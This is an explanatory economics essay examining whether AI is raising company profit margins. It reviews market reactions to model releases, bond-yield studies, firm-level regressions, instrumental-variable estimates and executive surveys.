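Investors reasoned that if good models were so cheap to train and run, the industry would need fewer chips than they had assumed. A small change in long-run expectations can cause a fall of that size. For the $125 share in the example, cutting expected growth from 4% a year to 3.2% lowers the price by 17%.

A cheaper model benefits almost everyone who might use one, and AI use grew after DeepSeek released R1. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) tracks use on OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes requests to many companies' models. Weekly use there rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in the week of R1's release to 58 trillion in July 2026. Use of the leading American laboratories' proprietary models grew nearly fortyfold, even as their share of the total fell from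 64% to 23%. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026. OpenRouter attracts people who like to switch models, so its growth overstates growth in AI use generally, but the direction is clear enough. The fall in Nvidia's share price was therefore a misleading sign if read as evidence that AI would spread more slowly, because the opposite happened.

Taboga compares this episode with the release of Kimi K3, a much larger model from the Chinese company Moonshot, in July 2026.

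| Change in price | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| MiniMax (Chinese AI company) | n/a | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI (Chinese AI company) | n/a | −35.1% |

The two American indices fell by almost the same amounts, but different companies took the heaviest losses. Moonshot charged prices close to those of the best American models, so K3 gave investors little reason to expect lower spending on chips, but it did give them reason to worry about Moonshot's direct competitors. Taboga doesn't claim that either model caused the moves, because both windows were during an earnings season and the second also included a new escalation of the war with Iran and a wider fall in chip shares.

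### Who investors expect to keep the gains

In early 2026, investors sold shares in software companies because they expected AI to spread quickly. Anthropic had released plugins for Claude Cowork, an AI agent for office work, including one that drafts and reviews contracts. Software and data companies lost about $300 billion of market value on 3 February, according to Tech Newsday's *Software shares drop as AI agents rattle investors* (2026). Shares in LegalZoom, which sells legal documents online, fell nearly 20%. By 10 February the S&P 500's software and services companies had lost about $1 trillion in under two weeks, according to Cyber Daily's *Anthropic's latest products cause stock market slump as traditional SaaS offerings questioned* (2026).

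An event study could not cleanly separate Anthropic's effect on software shares from other causes. Tech Newsday also attributes the fall to the rapid spread of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that books travel and writes emails. Software shares had already been weak before the plugins came out.

Suppose the $125 share belongs to a company that sells legal research by subscription. Investors start to expect its customers to do part of the work with AI, so they lower their forecast of dividend growth from 4% to 2%. The share's value falls by a third, to $5 ÷ 0.06, or $83. The customers are law firms, most of which are partnerships with no share price. If investors are right, AI is spreading through legal work and lawyers are saving money, but stock prices reflect only the publisher's loss.

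Share prices also leave out the time households save by using AI. Schubert and two colleagues tracked people's web browsing and estimated that ChatGPT made online chores such as travel planning and job searches 75% to 175% more efficient. He warns that the estimates are very sensitive to the assumptions, but the time saved would not count towards any listed company's profit.

Bart Hobijn and Boyan Jovanovic made a similar argument about computers in *The Information-Technology Revolution and the Stock Market* (2001). American shares were worth more than a year's GDP in 1972 and less than half of that by 1974. Hobijn and Jovanovic proposed that investors had realised that information technology would displace the companies then on the market, while the companies that would benefit did not yet exist or had not yet listed. The oil shock of 1973 is an obvious alternative explanation for the fall.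 Still, the argument shows how a new technology can lower share prices because investors expect it to succeed.

Eisfeldt and colleagues found signs of the same effect in 2022. Finance and transport companies lost value overall in the weeks after ChatGPT's release. The more exposed property and rental companies did worse than the less exposed ones, perhaps because investors expected new competitors to replace them.

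Some investors thought the software sell-off had gone too far. S&P Global reported that Dan Ives of the broker Wedbush had called the doomsday scenario "extremely overblown", because customers would not put their data at risk by switching. On 24 February, Anthropic announced that Cowork would connect to the products of several companies it had seemed to threaten, including Docusign, Intuit and Salesforce. Software shares jumped but did not fully recover.

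Software stocks' later recovery has two possible explanations. Investors may have decided that companies would adopt AI agents more slowly than they had feared. Or they may have decided that agents would spread just as fast, but that customers would buy them through the software they already had. Forecasts of strong revenue growth for software companies in 2026 don't show which explanation is right, because the sell-off mostly reflected fears about later years.

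A share price can also rise because a company changes its name. The shoe company Allbirds renamed itself as an AI company, and its shares jumped, though a new name doesn't change how a company makes its products. *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (2001), by Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau, found a similar effect among companies that adopted internet-style names in 1998 and 1999. Their shares gained about 74% more than expected over the ten days around the announcement, and the gain was similar whether or not the company did much business online. Some buyers may have misunderstood what the companies did, and others may have expected to resell the shares to more excited buyers. A fund that treated the rise in Allbirds shares as evidence of AI adoption would be mistaking investors' excitement for use of the technology.

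### The case for watching prices

Investors lose money when they are wrong, which gives them a reason to be right that executives on earnings calls don't have. Prices also combine what thousands of people know, sometimes very quickly. When the space shuttle Challenger exploded in January 1986, shares in Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, fell about 12% that day, while shares in the other main contractors fell about 3%. More than four months later, the official inquiry blamed a seal in Thiokol's booster. Michael Maloney and Harold Mulherin studied the episode in *The Complexity of Price Discovery in an Efficient Market* (2003) and could not identify who had known.

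Later job advertisements also give some support to the price movements that followed ChatGPT's release. Schubert found that, up to the end of 2024, companies with high exposure were much more likely to advertise for generative AI skills. The link was stronger at companies that already had technically skilled staff. In 2022 and 2023, investors had favoured exposed companies with a lot of data or with staff who could handle it, so they seem to have had a fair idea of which companies would adopt the technology. But the evidence of use here comes from the advertisements, and a researcher who had them would not need the prices.

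Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* that a high market value relative to the book value of assets is associated with deeper AI adoption only among technology companies.

Investors had an easier task in the Challenger case than they have with AI. They needed to work out which company would bear a loss, and the answer did not depend on how competitors would react over 20 years. With AI, they have to forecast what the technology will do, how quickly companies will use it, and how much of the gain competition will leave to shareholders. A careful event study can show that investors revised their combined forecast for one group of companies relative to another, and by roughly how much, but it can't show which part of the forecast they revised.

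### Interest rates after new models

A US government bond pays the same amount whichever companies profit from AI, so its price should depend on expectations for the whole economy. When investors want bonds more, prices rise and yields (the annual returns that new buyers lock in) fall.

Standard theory gives an approximate formula for interest rates after inflation:

real interest rate ≈ impatience + γ × expected growth in consumption + annual chance that saving becomes pointless − allowance for uncertainty

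The term γ describes how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. It is often set to 2, which means that if people expect annual consumption growth to be one percentage point higher, the interest rate rises by two points. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who think AI might kill everyone or make everything so abundant that money stops mattering. On this theory, both very hopeful and very frightening expectations about AI should raise long-term interest rates.

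*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, revised July 2026) examines 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields on long-term government bonds fell around these releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall often began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had early access.

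To see whether chance could explain this, the two economists picked random dates in the same years, measured the change in yields around them, and repeated this 5,000 times. With a window of 15 trading days on each side of the release, the probability of changes as large as the real ones occurring by chance was about 4%, after a correction for testing many bonds at once. With 30 days on each side, it was 13%, which most statisticians would not consider statistically significant.

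The study also sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases where the forecast date for artificial general intelligence moved closer, and changed little around the other 13, where it moved further away. This makes it less likely that the pattern is a coincidence of timing.

Taken literally, the formula implies that an average release lowered expected growth in consumption by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the annual chance of catastrophe or limitless abundance by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, the first figure adds up to 1.5 points of annual growth, which is hard to believe of forecasters who were hearing good news about technology. Andrews and Farboodi doubt the simple model and set out three other explanations:

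- AI may shift wealth towards people who own shares, so that the people who buy safe bonds expect to be poorer even if the economy grows faster.
- The gains may go to rich households, which save more of their money and put some of it into bonds.
- Faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. Kung, Lustig and Paron favour this explanation on the blog thetwocents, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*.

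The price of insurance against a US government default barely changed around the releases, which counts somewhat against the third explanation. The first two explanations are harder to test.

Andrews and Farboodi also found little systematic movement in the S&P 500 or Nvidia's share price around the 30 dates when better AI models arrived. In the example of the $125 share, a 0.1-percentage-point fall in the discount rate should raise the price by 2.6%. Either investors lowered their profit forecasts at the same time, or ordinary volatility hid the increase.

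The bond result depends on which models are included. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) added open models, which anyone can download and run, such as those from Meta, Alibaba and Mistral, for a total of 23 open and 24 closed models. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around the typical closed release and rose about as much around the typical open one. Across all 47 models, the net change was close to zero.

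Björkegren suggests that investors may expect the gains from open models to go to different people, or that companies may borrow more to run models on their own equipment. He found no clear difference between better and worse models, or between releases that brought forecasts of general AI closer and those that pushed them back, which conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's results for their own sample. If bond investors care more about a model's licence than its capability, a fall in yields is a poor measure of AI progress and an even poorer measure of how many businesses use AI.

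## How do economists isolate AI's effect on a firm's results?

The effect of AI on a company is the difference between its actual results and the results it would have had without AI. Economists can't observe the results without AI, so they estimate them from other companies, the same company's earlier years, or its managers' judgment, and each of these can mislead. Many studies also estimate the effect on productivity rather than profit, and a productivity gain widens the margin only if the company keeps some of the gain as profit.

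### Comparing users with non-users

The simplest method compares companies that use AI with companies that don't. *Does Artificial Intelligence benefit UK businesses?* (2023) estimated that British companies using AI had 35% higher labour productivity (output per worker) than the others. The paper itself treats this as an overestimate, because whatever makes a company productive probably also makes it more likely to adopt AI. The measured gap has two parts:

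gap between users and non-users = effect of AI on the users + gap that would have existed anyway

Comparing companies that use AI with those that don't isolates AI's effect only if the two groups would perform equally well on average without it. Suppose AI has no effect. Of 100 companies, 40 are well run and produce $150,000 per worker, and 60 are ordinary and produce $100,000. If 30 of the well-run companies and 20 of the ordinary ones use AI, users average $130,000 per worker and non-users $110,000. An economist would measure an 18% gap and might credit AI with all of it.

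In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) found that British companies with higher productivity, more employees and higher pay were more likely to use AI, even after allowing for their industry. Companies whose productivity had grown faster in 2025 were also more likely to use it, which could mean that AI helped them or that growing companies buy more software.

Economists can adjust for measurable differences between companies, such as size and past productivity. In French data, Flavio Calvino and Luca Fontanelli found that the productivity advantage of companies that build their own AI remains after such adjustments, but the advantage of companies that buy it does not. Castellacci (2026) highlights this result in *From the firm- to the application-level*, which reviews 44 recent company-level studies. Most companies outside the technology sector buy their AI, so the French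 result is a reason to doubt simple comparisons especially for them.

Errors in measuring which companies use AI tend to make its estimated effect too small. About 7% of American companies say they use AI to produce goods or services, but 17% say they use it when the question covers any business function, according to a study that Castellacci cites. Suppose that AI raises productivity by 4%. If 70% of the companies labelled as users really use AI, and so do 20% of those labelled as non-users, actual use differs by only 50 percentage points between the groups. The measured gap is then 2%, half the true effect. Castellacci adds that a company may have many AI applications at once, some bought and some built, so a single label for the company averages over very different applications. Only four of the 44 studies recorded what companies used AI for.

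### Fixed effects and the S&P 500

Economists can compare each company with itself over time instead of comparing strong companies with weak ones. They add a constant for each company to the regression, called a fixed effect, which accounts for whatever stays the same about that company, such as its location or a long-standing brand. A constant for each year accounts for whatever affects all companies alike, such as a recession. The regression then tests whether a company's results rise above their usual level in the years when it uses more AI.

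Fixed effects require data on each company's AI use in several years. The British study recorded it only once, so it could not use them. Yu and colleagues built a yearly record for 510 S&P 500 companies from 2016 to 2025. They took every paragraph that mentioned AI from the companies' annual reports to the US market regulator and had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini score each company's use from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means no sign of use, 2 means exploring, 3 means use in particular products or processes, 4 means production use with an expected financial benefit, and 5 means that AI is central to the business. In 2025, 11% of the companies scored 5 and 10% scored 4.

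They then estimated, in simplified form:

net margin of a company in a given year = constant for the company + constant for the year + effect of its AI score + unexplained remainder

The table gives their estimates for companies outside technology, in percentage points of net margin relative to a score of 1. An asterisk marks an estimate unlikely to arise by chance (significant at the 5% level).

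| AI score | No fixed effects | Company and year effects | Company and sector-year effects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | −0.5 | −1.7 | −1.6 |
| 3 | −2.4* | −2.7* | −1.7 |
| 4 | +2.7 | +2.4 | +3.2 |
| 5 | −2.9 | +12.6* | +15.0* |

In the last column, a constant for each sector in each year replaces the yearly constant, so that a boom in one industry does not count as an effect of AI. Technology companies that scored 5 had margins 5.0 points higher with company and year constants, and 2.6 points higher with sector-year constants.

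Outside the technology sector, the estimate for a score of 5 changes from −2.9 to +12.6 when the regression includes company fixed effects. Without them, the regression compares deep users with other companies, and deep users have slightly lower margins. Adding them changes the comparison to deep users' own past, and their margins have risen a great deal since then. It isn't clear why they rose.

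A rise of 12.6 points is too large for AI to have caused. The average net margin in the data is 12%, so deep use of AI would have to double it, yet the executives quoted on earnings calls seldom put a number on any gain. The estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error of 4.2 points and a plausible range of about 4 to 21 points. Only 19 companies outside technology had reached a score of 5. The true uncertainty may be greater, because the standard errors don't appear to account for how similar a company's margins are from year to year.

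Fixed effects remove only what stays constant, so they fail when something else changes along with AI use. The cruise line Carnival had an AI-use score of 1 in every year until 2024 and 4 in 2025. In 2021, with most of its ships in port because of the pandemic, it lost $9.5 billion on revenue of $1.9 billion. By 2025 its margin was far above its ten-year average because people were taking cruises again, and the regression attributes part of that recovery to AI. The yearly constants do not prevent this, because they subtract only the pandemic's effect on the average company, and cruise lines suffered far more.

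Extreme margins can dominate the results. The lowest net margin in the data is −854%, at a company that scored 3. That matches the drugmaker Moderna in 2019, the year before its Covid-19 vaccine, when it lost $514 million on revenue of $60.2 million. This observation lowers the average margin at score 3 by about 0.9 percentage points, nearly half of the gap between the averages at scores 1 and 3. The median margin is higher at score 3 (12%) than at score 1 (11%). Yu and colleagues interpret lower margins at scores 2 and 3 and higher margins at 5 as a J-curve, but a few years of extreme losses may account for much of the dip.

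An outlier could also have inflated the estimate for deep use. Suppose 50 yearly observations outside technology have a score of 5, and three of them come from a company whose margin has risen by 200 points since its early years for unrelated reasons. Those three alone would raise the average gain by 12 points.

Yu and colleagues found that two companies accounted for a large part of their estimate for market value. Outside the technology sector, deep users of AI had a market value about 21% lower relative to their book value, after controlling for company and year effects. The two companies were Align Technology, which makes dental aligners and faced weak demand, and the payroll company Paycom, which was gaining customers more slowly. Without them, the gap shrank to about 12% and was no longer significant at the 5% level. Yu and colleagues report no similar check for net margins.

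The AI score partly reflects the financial results it is supposed to explain. To score a 5, a company must have AI as a core part of its "strategy and financial performance", so a company whose AI investments pay off is more likely to earn a 5 than one with the same systems and poor results.

The scores also change erratically from year to year. Visa scored 4 in 2020, 1 in 2021 and 5 in 2024, and the meat producer Tyson Foods went from 4 to 1 in a single year. Neither company's use of AI is likely to have changed that sharply. Netflix scored 1 every year, although it has long used machine learning to recommend films. Yu and colleagues compared industry averages of the scores with averages from a Census Bureau survey and from data on business spending, and found correlations of 0.76 and 0.87. But fixed effects depend on measuring changes at each company accurately, which industry averages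 don't test.

If AI had raised margins by replacing labour, revenue per employee should have risen. The estimate for deep users outside technology is −0.1%, though the plausible range of about −7% to +7% is too wide to rule out a sizeable gain. Deep users had also become about 22% larger by headcount. With growing headcount, widening margins and no measured increase in revenue per employee, they look more like companies that were doing well and invested in AI along the way than companies where AI replaced labour.

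Yu and colleagues make no causal claim and call their coefficients correlations. They point out that better management could improve both AI use and profit, and that profitable companies can more easily afford AI. They also propose using the previous year's AI score, since this year's profit cannot have caused last year's AI use. That would not solve the problem if companies buy AI because they expect a good year.

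### Difference-in-differences

A difference-in-differences study compares the change among AI users with the change among non-users over the same period:

effect = (users after − users before) − (non-users after − non-users before)

If the average margin rises from 10% to 13% at firms that use AI and from 8% to 9.5% at firms that don't, the estimated effect of AI is 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 percentage points. The two groups' margins can differ permanently, but the method assumes that both would have changed by the same amount without AI, which economists call parallel trends. Economists can check whether the groups' margins moved together before adoption, but not whether they would have continued to without AI.

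Morgan Stanley's comparison of AI adopters with the MSCI World index is a crude version of this method. The bank's analysts chose the adopters after seeing most of the results, so there was no reason to expect the two groups to follow parallel trends.

Another problem arises when companies adopt AI at different times, because earlier adopters can end up in the comparison group. Suppose one company adopted AI in 2023 and its margin has widened by one percentage point a year since. Another adopts in 2025 and also gains a point that year. Comparing their gains in 2025 gives an estimated effect of zero, although AI raised both margins. Newer versions of the method avoid this by comparing new adopters only with companies that have not yet adopted.

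Competition can distort comparisons between companies that use AI and those that don't. If AI users cut their prices, non-users may have to follow. Suppose users' margins stay at 12% while non-users' fall from 12% to 10%. The estimated effect of AI is +2 points, which is correct in that a company is better off with AI than without it, but the average margin has fallen. Even a perfect company-level estimate therefore does not show how AI has changed margins across an industry.

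Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) applied the method to workers in Denmark, where researchers can link surveys to official records of pay and employment. Their data cover about 25,000 workers at about 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations that AI chatbots should affect. They compared changes in pay and hours between workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use and workers whose employers did not. They found effects close to zero up to 2024, and could rule out an average effect on earnings or hours of more than 1%. But workers reported saving around 3% of their hours on average.

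This is better evidence than the S&P 500 regressions because the records are accurate, the sample is large, and workers' use of AI varied partly because of their employers' policies, not just their own ambition. But it measures pay and hours, not profit, and it ends in 2024, when companies used AI much less intensively than they do now. It shows that widespread use of chatbots can leave a company's wage bill almost unchanged, at least in the first two years. If a company pays the same people for the same hours, it can gain from AI only if they produce more value in that time.

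### Instrumental variables

The ideal experiment would give AI to a random half of companies. Without one, economists look for an instrument, something that makes some companies more likely to use AI but has no other connection to their results. They then divide the difference it makes to results by the difference it makes to AI use:

effect of AI = difference in results between companies with a high and a low value of the instrument ÷ difference in their AI use

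Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) used this method for the European Union in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*. They linked a European Investment Bank investment survey to the accounts of more than 12,000 non-financial companies in the EU and the United States. Their instrument for a European company's AI use was the adoption rate among similar American companies. A European manufacturer's good management cannot have caused American manufacturers to adopt AI, so the instrument removes that source of bias. They estimate that AI raises labour productivity by 4%.

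Suppose 40% of European companies use AI when their American peers use it heavily, and 20% use it when their peers don't. If companies with heavy-using peers are 0.8% more productive, dividing 0.8% by the 20-point gap in AI use (0.2) gives an estimated 4% productivity gain from using AI.

Because of the division, small violations of the assumption can change the estimate a lot. If half of that 0.8% came from worldwide demand for those industries' products, the true effect would be 2% instead of 4%. Some of the industries where American companies adopt AI fastest have probably done well on both sides of the Atlantic for other reasons. The accuracy of the 4% estimate depends on how well the comparison of similar companies removes such differences.

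The estimate is still the most useful of those described here, partly because its size is believable, at about one-ninth of the 35% in the British comparison. Suppose a company spends 30% of its revenue on pay. If each worker produces 4% more, the company needs 3.8% less labour for the same output and saves about 1.2% of revenue. If it kept all the saving and the AI were free, its margin would widen by 1.2 points. In practice the margin would widen by less, because workers at companies using AI earn more and, as Aldasoro and colleagues find, companies need to invest in software, data and training to get the full benefit. They also find that the gains go mainly to medium and large companies.

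Medical devices offer an unusually good record of when companies put AI into their products, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must clear each device before it reaches patients. The FDA's list had 1,247 AI-enabled devices by December 2025, most of them in radiology. In *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry*, Shermatov, Robin and Geuna (2026) linked the list to patents, scientific publications and company accounts. In their model, research collaboration on AI makes a company more likely to launch an AI device, which may then affect its productivity and margin. The instruments include the company's AI publications, its distance from the nearest centre of AI research and its earlier AI patents.

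The table gives their main estimates for the last step, with an asterisk marking significance at the 5% level. Each figure is the change in the logarithm of the outcome as the predicted chance of launching an AI device rises from zero to one. The linear and probit rows use different methods to predict that chance.

| Outcome | Small companies | Large companies | All companies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
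| Labour productivity, linear | 0.85* | 2.02 | 1.62* |
| Labour productivity, probit | 0.98* | 0.54 | 1.87* |
| Profit margin, linear | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.69* |
| Profit margin, probit | −0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

The productivity estimates are consistently positive, though the effect is unclear for large companies, while only one of the six margin estimates is statistically significant at the 5% level. Shermatov and colleagues suggest that competitors' devices erode the pricing power of the companies that launch first, so only the productivity gain lasts. That would be a direct example of AI spreading through an industry without widening its margins.

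These results call for caution, partly because the productivity estimates are implausibly large. A coefficient of 1.62 means that a company certain to launch an AI device would have five times the value added per employee of a company certain not to. Companies with many AI patents and publications also tend to have highly trained staff, who would probably produce more value per head with or without an AI device. If so, the instruments affect productivity directly and the method fails. A standard statistical test of the instruments for research collaboration also showed a possible problem in the full sample, though not for small or large companies separately. The researchers could not use company fixed effects, because many companies appear in the data only once.

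The other reason is that the margin and productivity results come from different samples, one of 590 companies and the other of 433. The logarithm of a negative margin is undefined, so the margin estimates probably leave out loss-making years. The weaker result for margins may therefore reflect which companies remain in the sample as well as competition. These companies also sell products that contain AI, so their results may not apply well to companies that buy AI to do office work.

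Tania Babina and co-authors (2024) used a similar approach in an earlier study of the years before generative AI. They measured a company's AI investment by counting employees whose CVs listed AI skills. Their instrument was the company's past links to universities that happened to be strong in AI research, which made AI specialists easier to hire once demand for them took off. Companies that invested more in AI grew faster and launched more products, with the gains concentrated in larger companies, but sales per worker did not rise. An investor looking for wider margins might have missed this use of AI, since a company can grow without widening its margin.

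### Asking executives

Economists can also ask managers how much AI has changed their company's results. Managers answer by comparing what happened with what they think would have happened without AI, so the method assumes they can judge this accurately.

Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks ran three of the four national surveys, which makes it easier to recruit real executives, and executives have less reason to boast to a central bank than to shareholders. About 69% of the companies used AI, yet 89% of executives reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years and more than 90% reported none on employment. At least 58% of the companies must therefore have used AI and seen no effect on productivity.

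The average productivity gain across all companies was 0.29% over three years. Almost all of it comes from the 11% of companies that reported an effect, whose average must have been about 2.6%. Executives chose between a few ranges, such as "no impact" or an increase of less than 5%, and the researchers assigned a number to each. An executive who thought AI had raised productivity by 0.3% might well have ticked "no impact". If everyone in that category had gained 0.3%, the overall average would be nearly twice as high, though still small.

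The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. American executives expected a productivity gain of 2.3%. Yotzov and colleagues point out that their respondents have forecast their own sales and employment well in the past. But executives can check a sales forecast against the accounts, and the accounts don't record what sales would have been without AI, so executives may be much worse at explaining sales than at forecasting them.

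Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, tested executives' answers against each other. They surveyed 748 senior financial executives at American companies in late 2025 and early 2026. They asked how much AI had raised labour productivity, and separately how much it had changed revenue and the number of employees. The separate answers imply a productivity gain of their own:

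implied productivity gain = percentage change in revenue due to AI − percentage change in employment due to AI

| | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gain that executives reported | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Gain implied by revenue and employment | 0.6% | 1.8% |

Baslandze and colleagues think the gap arises mostly because revenue takes time to respond and better quality doesn't show up in sales at first. They note that the gain reported for 2025 is about the same as the gain implied for 2026, as if revenue were catching up a year late. That is suggestive, but the 2026 figures are forecasts by the same executives who reported the 2025 gains, so the match shows only that they expect revenue to catch up.

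Executives may also overestimate their gains. A manager sees that a report took one hour instead of three and concludes that productivity has risen, but if nobody spends the two hours saved on work that customers pay for, revenue doesn't change. In that case the lower figure is the right one for anybody interested in profit, even though the time saving is real.

One survey found a gain of 0.29% over three years and the other a gain of 1.8% in a single year, largely because they asked different questions. Yotzov and colleagues asked about sales per employee, so their result is better compared with the other survey's implied gain of 0.6% than with its 1.8%. The rest of the difference could come from the mix of companies or from the ranges that respondents chose from. The typical company reported no gain in either survey, and Baslandze and colleagues put the median gain for 2025 at zero on both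 measures.

A gain of 0.6% would be very hard to see in a company's accounts. If a company has revenue of $100 million and a margin of 12%, and AI raises its revenue by 0.6% at no extra cost, its margin rises to 12.5%. The actual change would be smaller, because some of the extra sales would need materials and delivery, and the AI costs money. A modest movement in fuel prices or wages could outweigh it in a single quarter.

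### When revenue stands in for output

Productivity is output divided by the inputs used to produce it. Few companies publish how many units they make, so most of these studies use revenue or value added instead. Economists call the result revenue-based productivity. It changes both when a company becomes more efficient and when its prices change.

Baslandze and colleagues split the implied gain into two parts. About 15% comes from capital deepening, which means giving each worker more equipment and software. The rest is revenue-based total factor productivity, the residual growth in revenue that extra workers and capital don't explain. They say this residual may include efficiency, better products, changes in purchased inputs and higher markups.

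The problem is deeper than a little contamination by prices. Let c be the cost of a fixed bundle of inputs, such as an hour of labour with the materials and equipment it uses, and A the number of units the company makes from that bundle. If every unit costs the same to make, the cost of one more unit is c ÷ A. The price is the markup times that cost:

price = markup × c ÷ A

Revenue-based productivity is the revenue from one bundle, which is the price times A:

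revenue per bundle = price × A = markup × c

The efficiency term, A, has cancelled out. If input costs do not change, revenue-based productivity rises only when the markup rises.

Suppose a company spends $80 on inputs to make one unit, which it sells for $100, a markup of 1.25. It then adopts AI and makes 1.25 units from the same inputs, so the cost per unit falls to $64.

| | Before AI | After AI, company keeps its price | After AI, company keeps its markup |
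| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Units per bundle | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Price | $100 | $100 | $80 |
| Revenue per bundle | $100 | $125 | $100 |
| Markup | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.25 |

AI has made the company 25% more efficient in both of the last two columns. Revenue-based productivity rises by 25% if the company holds its price, and not at all if competition forces it to pass the saving on to customers. A study that uses revenue can therefore miss the same gains that profit margins miss. A finding of no effect on revenue per employee, such as the one for the S&P 500, doesn't rule out large gains for customers.

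The opposite error is also possible, because revenue per worker can rise when nobody works more efficiently. German petrol stations earned wider margins on the same fuel when both they and a competitor adopted pricing software. This would have raised their revenue per worker as long as they did not lose too many customers.

Official statistics adjust revenue for price changes by dividing it by an industry price index. This removes the average price change but not the differences in price changes between companies, which matter when comparing AI users with non-users. If AI users cut their prices by 3% and the industry's average price falls by 1%, the adjustment understates the users' output by about 2%.

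Revenue can also move between companies without any gain in total output. Baslandze and colleagues found that implied productivity had grown more at companies that invested in AI to improve their products or reach customers, while companies that wanted to cut labour costs showed no clear gain. Better marketing may win a customer from a competitor, which raises one company's revenue-based productivity and lowers the other's. A survey that asked each company only about its own AI would pick up the first company's gain but probably miss the competitor's loss, since the competitor may not know that another company's AI caused it.

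Another weakness of revenue per employee is that a company can raise it by buying work that its own staff used to do. Suppose a company with 50 employees and revenue of $10 million replaces five support workers, who cost $300,000 a year, with an AI service that costs the same. Revenue per employee rises by 11%, from $200,000 to about $222,000, while total costs, profit and the margin stay the same. Value added per employee corrects for this by subtracting the cost of the service, so it rises by less.

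Economists can separate a firm's efficiency from its pricing when they have data on physical quantities, such as litres of fuel or tonnes of steel. They have little such data for insurance, software or legal advice, where quality varies and the unit of output is hard to define. Companies are using generative AI most in these kinds of work.

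## Can AI spread widely while margins stay flat?

In a series of notes in 2026, Torsten Slok argued that AI had paid off for the companies that sell it and for hardly anyone else. He compared the Magnificent Seven with the S&P 493, the rest of the S&P 500.

| | Magnificent Seven | S&P 493 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Profit margin, first quarter of 2023 | about 15% | about 10% |
| Profit margin, first quarter of 2026 | about 25% | about 10% |
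| Revenue per worker, 2022 | $550,000 | about $550,000 |
| Revenue per worker, 2026 | almost $800,000 | about $550,000 |

The margins come from Rogelberg (2026), *Top economist says AI just hasn’t delivered on the productivity hype*, and the revenue figures from Wheatley (2026), *Apollo analysis shows no one besides the biggest tech giants is seeing*. According to TechSpot, Slok adjusted revenue per worker for inflation. That measure has been flat at the 493 since 2019, three years before ChatGPT's release.

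In August, Slok (2026) reviewed profit margins in the sectors outside technology. Health care margins had halved since 2015. Margins at companies that sell food and household goods were stuck near 6%, and energy and materials companies had lost most of their gains from 2022 and 2023. Where margins had improved, he saw an ordinary cyclical recovery. The summary of his October note, Apollo's *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector*, puts the financial payoff outside technology at "zero".

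Slok's position is more cautious than that word suggests. In June, he wrote that software companies could build AI into their products almost overnight, but that banks, hospitals, manufacturers and builders would first have to redesign their processes and put their data in order, which he thought could delay their gains for years. He mainly warned investors that they had priced shares as if the gains would take five months when they might take five years. In October he went further and wrote that mainstream companies were unwilling to pay for the latest models. Only this last claim is directly about how far AI has spread.

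Apollo is an investment firm that manages roughly $1 trillion. It sells private credit and private equity, which compete with listed shares for investors' money, so doubts about share prices may help its business. But the figures come mostly from data that other analysts can check, so this isn't a reason to dismiss them. Economists at other financial firms interpret them differently. Jan Hatzius of Goldman Sachs, for example, expects AI investment to eventually raise productivity and profits across the economy.

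The 493's margin may not have stayed flat through the middle of 2026. Their earnings grew 31.8% in the second quarter, so the margin stayed flat only if revenue grew just as fast. If revenue grew by 12%, a 10% margin would have risen to 11.8%. But much of the earnings growth came from chip sales, oil prices and one-off gains, so it does little to show that AI users are earning more.

Companies that use AI heavily can still have flat margins if they are still paying to reorganise, if their competitors have bought the same systems, or if the gains are too small to see.

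### When competitors buy the same system

Take the manufacturer whose product costs $87 to make and sells for $100. AI lowers the unit cost by 3%, or $2.61, to $84.39. The margin then depends on the price the company charges.

| Decision | Price | Profit per unit | Margin | Pass-through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the price | $100.00 | $15.61 | 15.6% | 0% |
| Pass on half the saving | $98.70 | $14.31 | 14.5% | 50% |
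| Pass on the whole saving | $97.39 | $13.00 | 13.3% | 100% |
| Keep the percentage markup | $97.00 | $12.61 | 13.0% | 115% |

In the last row, the price and the cost both fall by 3%, so the margin stays at 13%. Pass-through is above 100% because the price falls by $3.00 and the cost by only $2.61. The company earns 39 cents less per unit and has to sell about 3% more units to make the same total profit. An analyst who looked only at the margin would see no change, although the product is cheaper to make and buy.

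Competition largely determines which row a company ends up in. In a simple textbook model, several companies sell the same product, each decides how much to make, and the quantity that customers buy falls in a straight line as the price rises. If n companies all have the same unit cost c, and a is the price at which customers stop buying altogether, then:

price = (a + n × c) ÷ (n + 1)

When every company's cost falls by $1, the price falls by n ÷ (n + 1) dollars, where n is the number of companies. A company with no competitors passes on 50 cents of each dollar saved and keeps the rest. The figure is 67 cents with two companies, 80 cents with four and 90 cents with nine.

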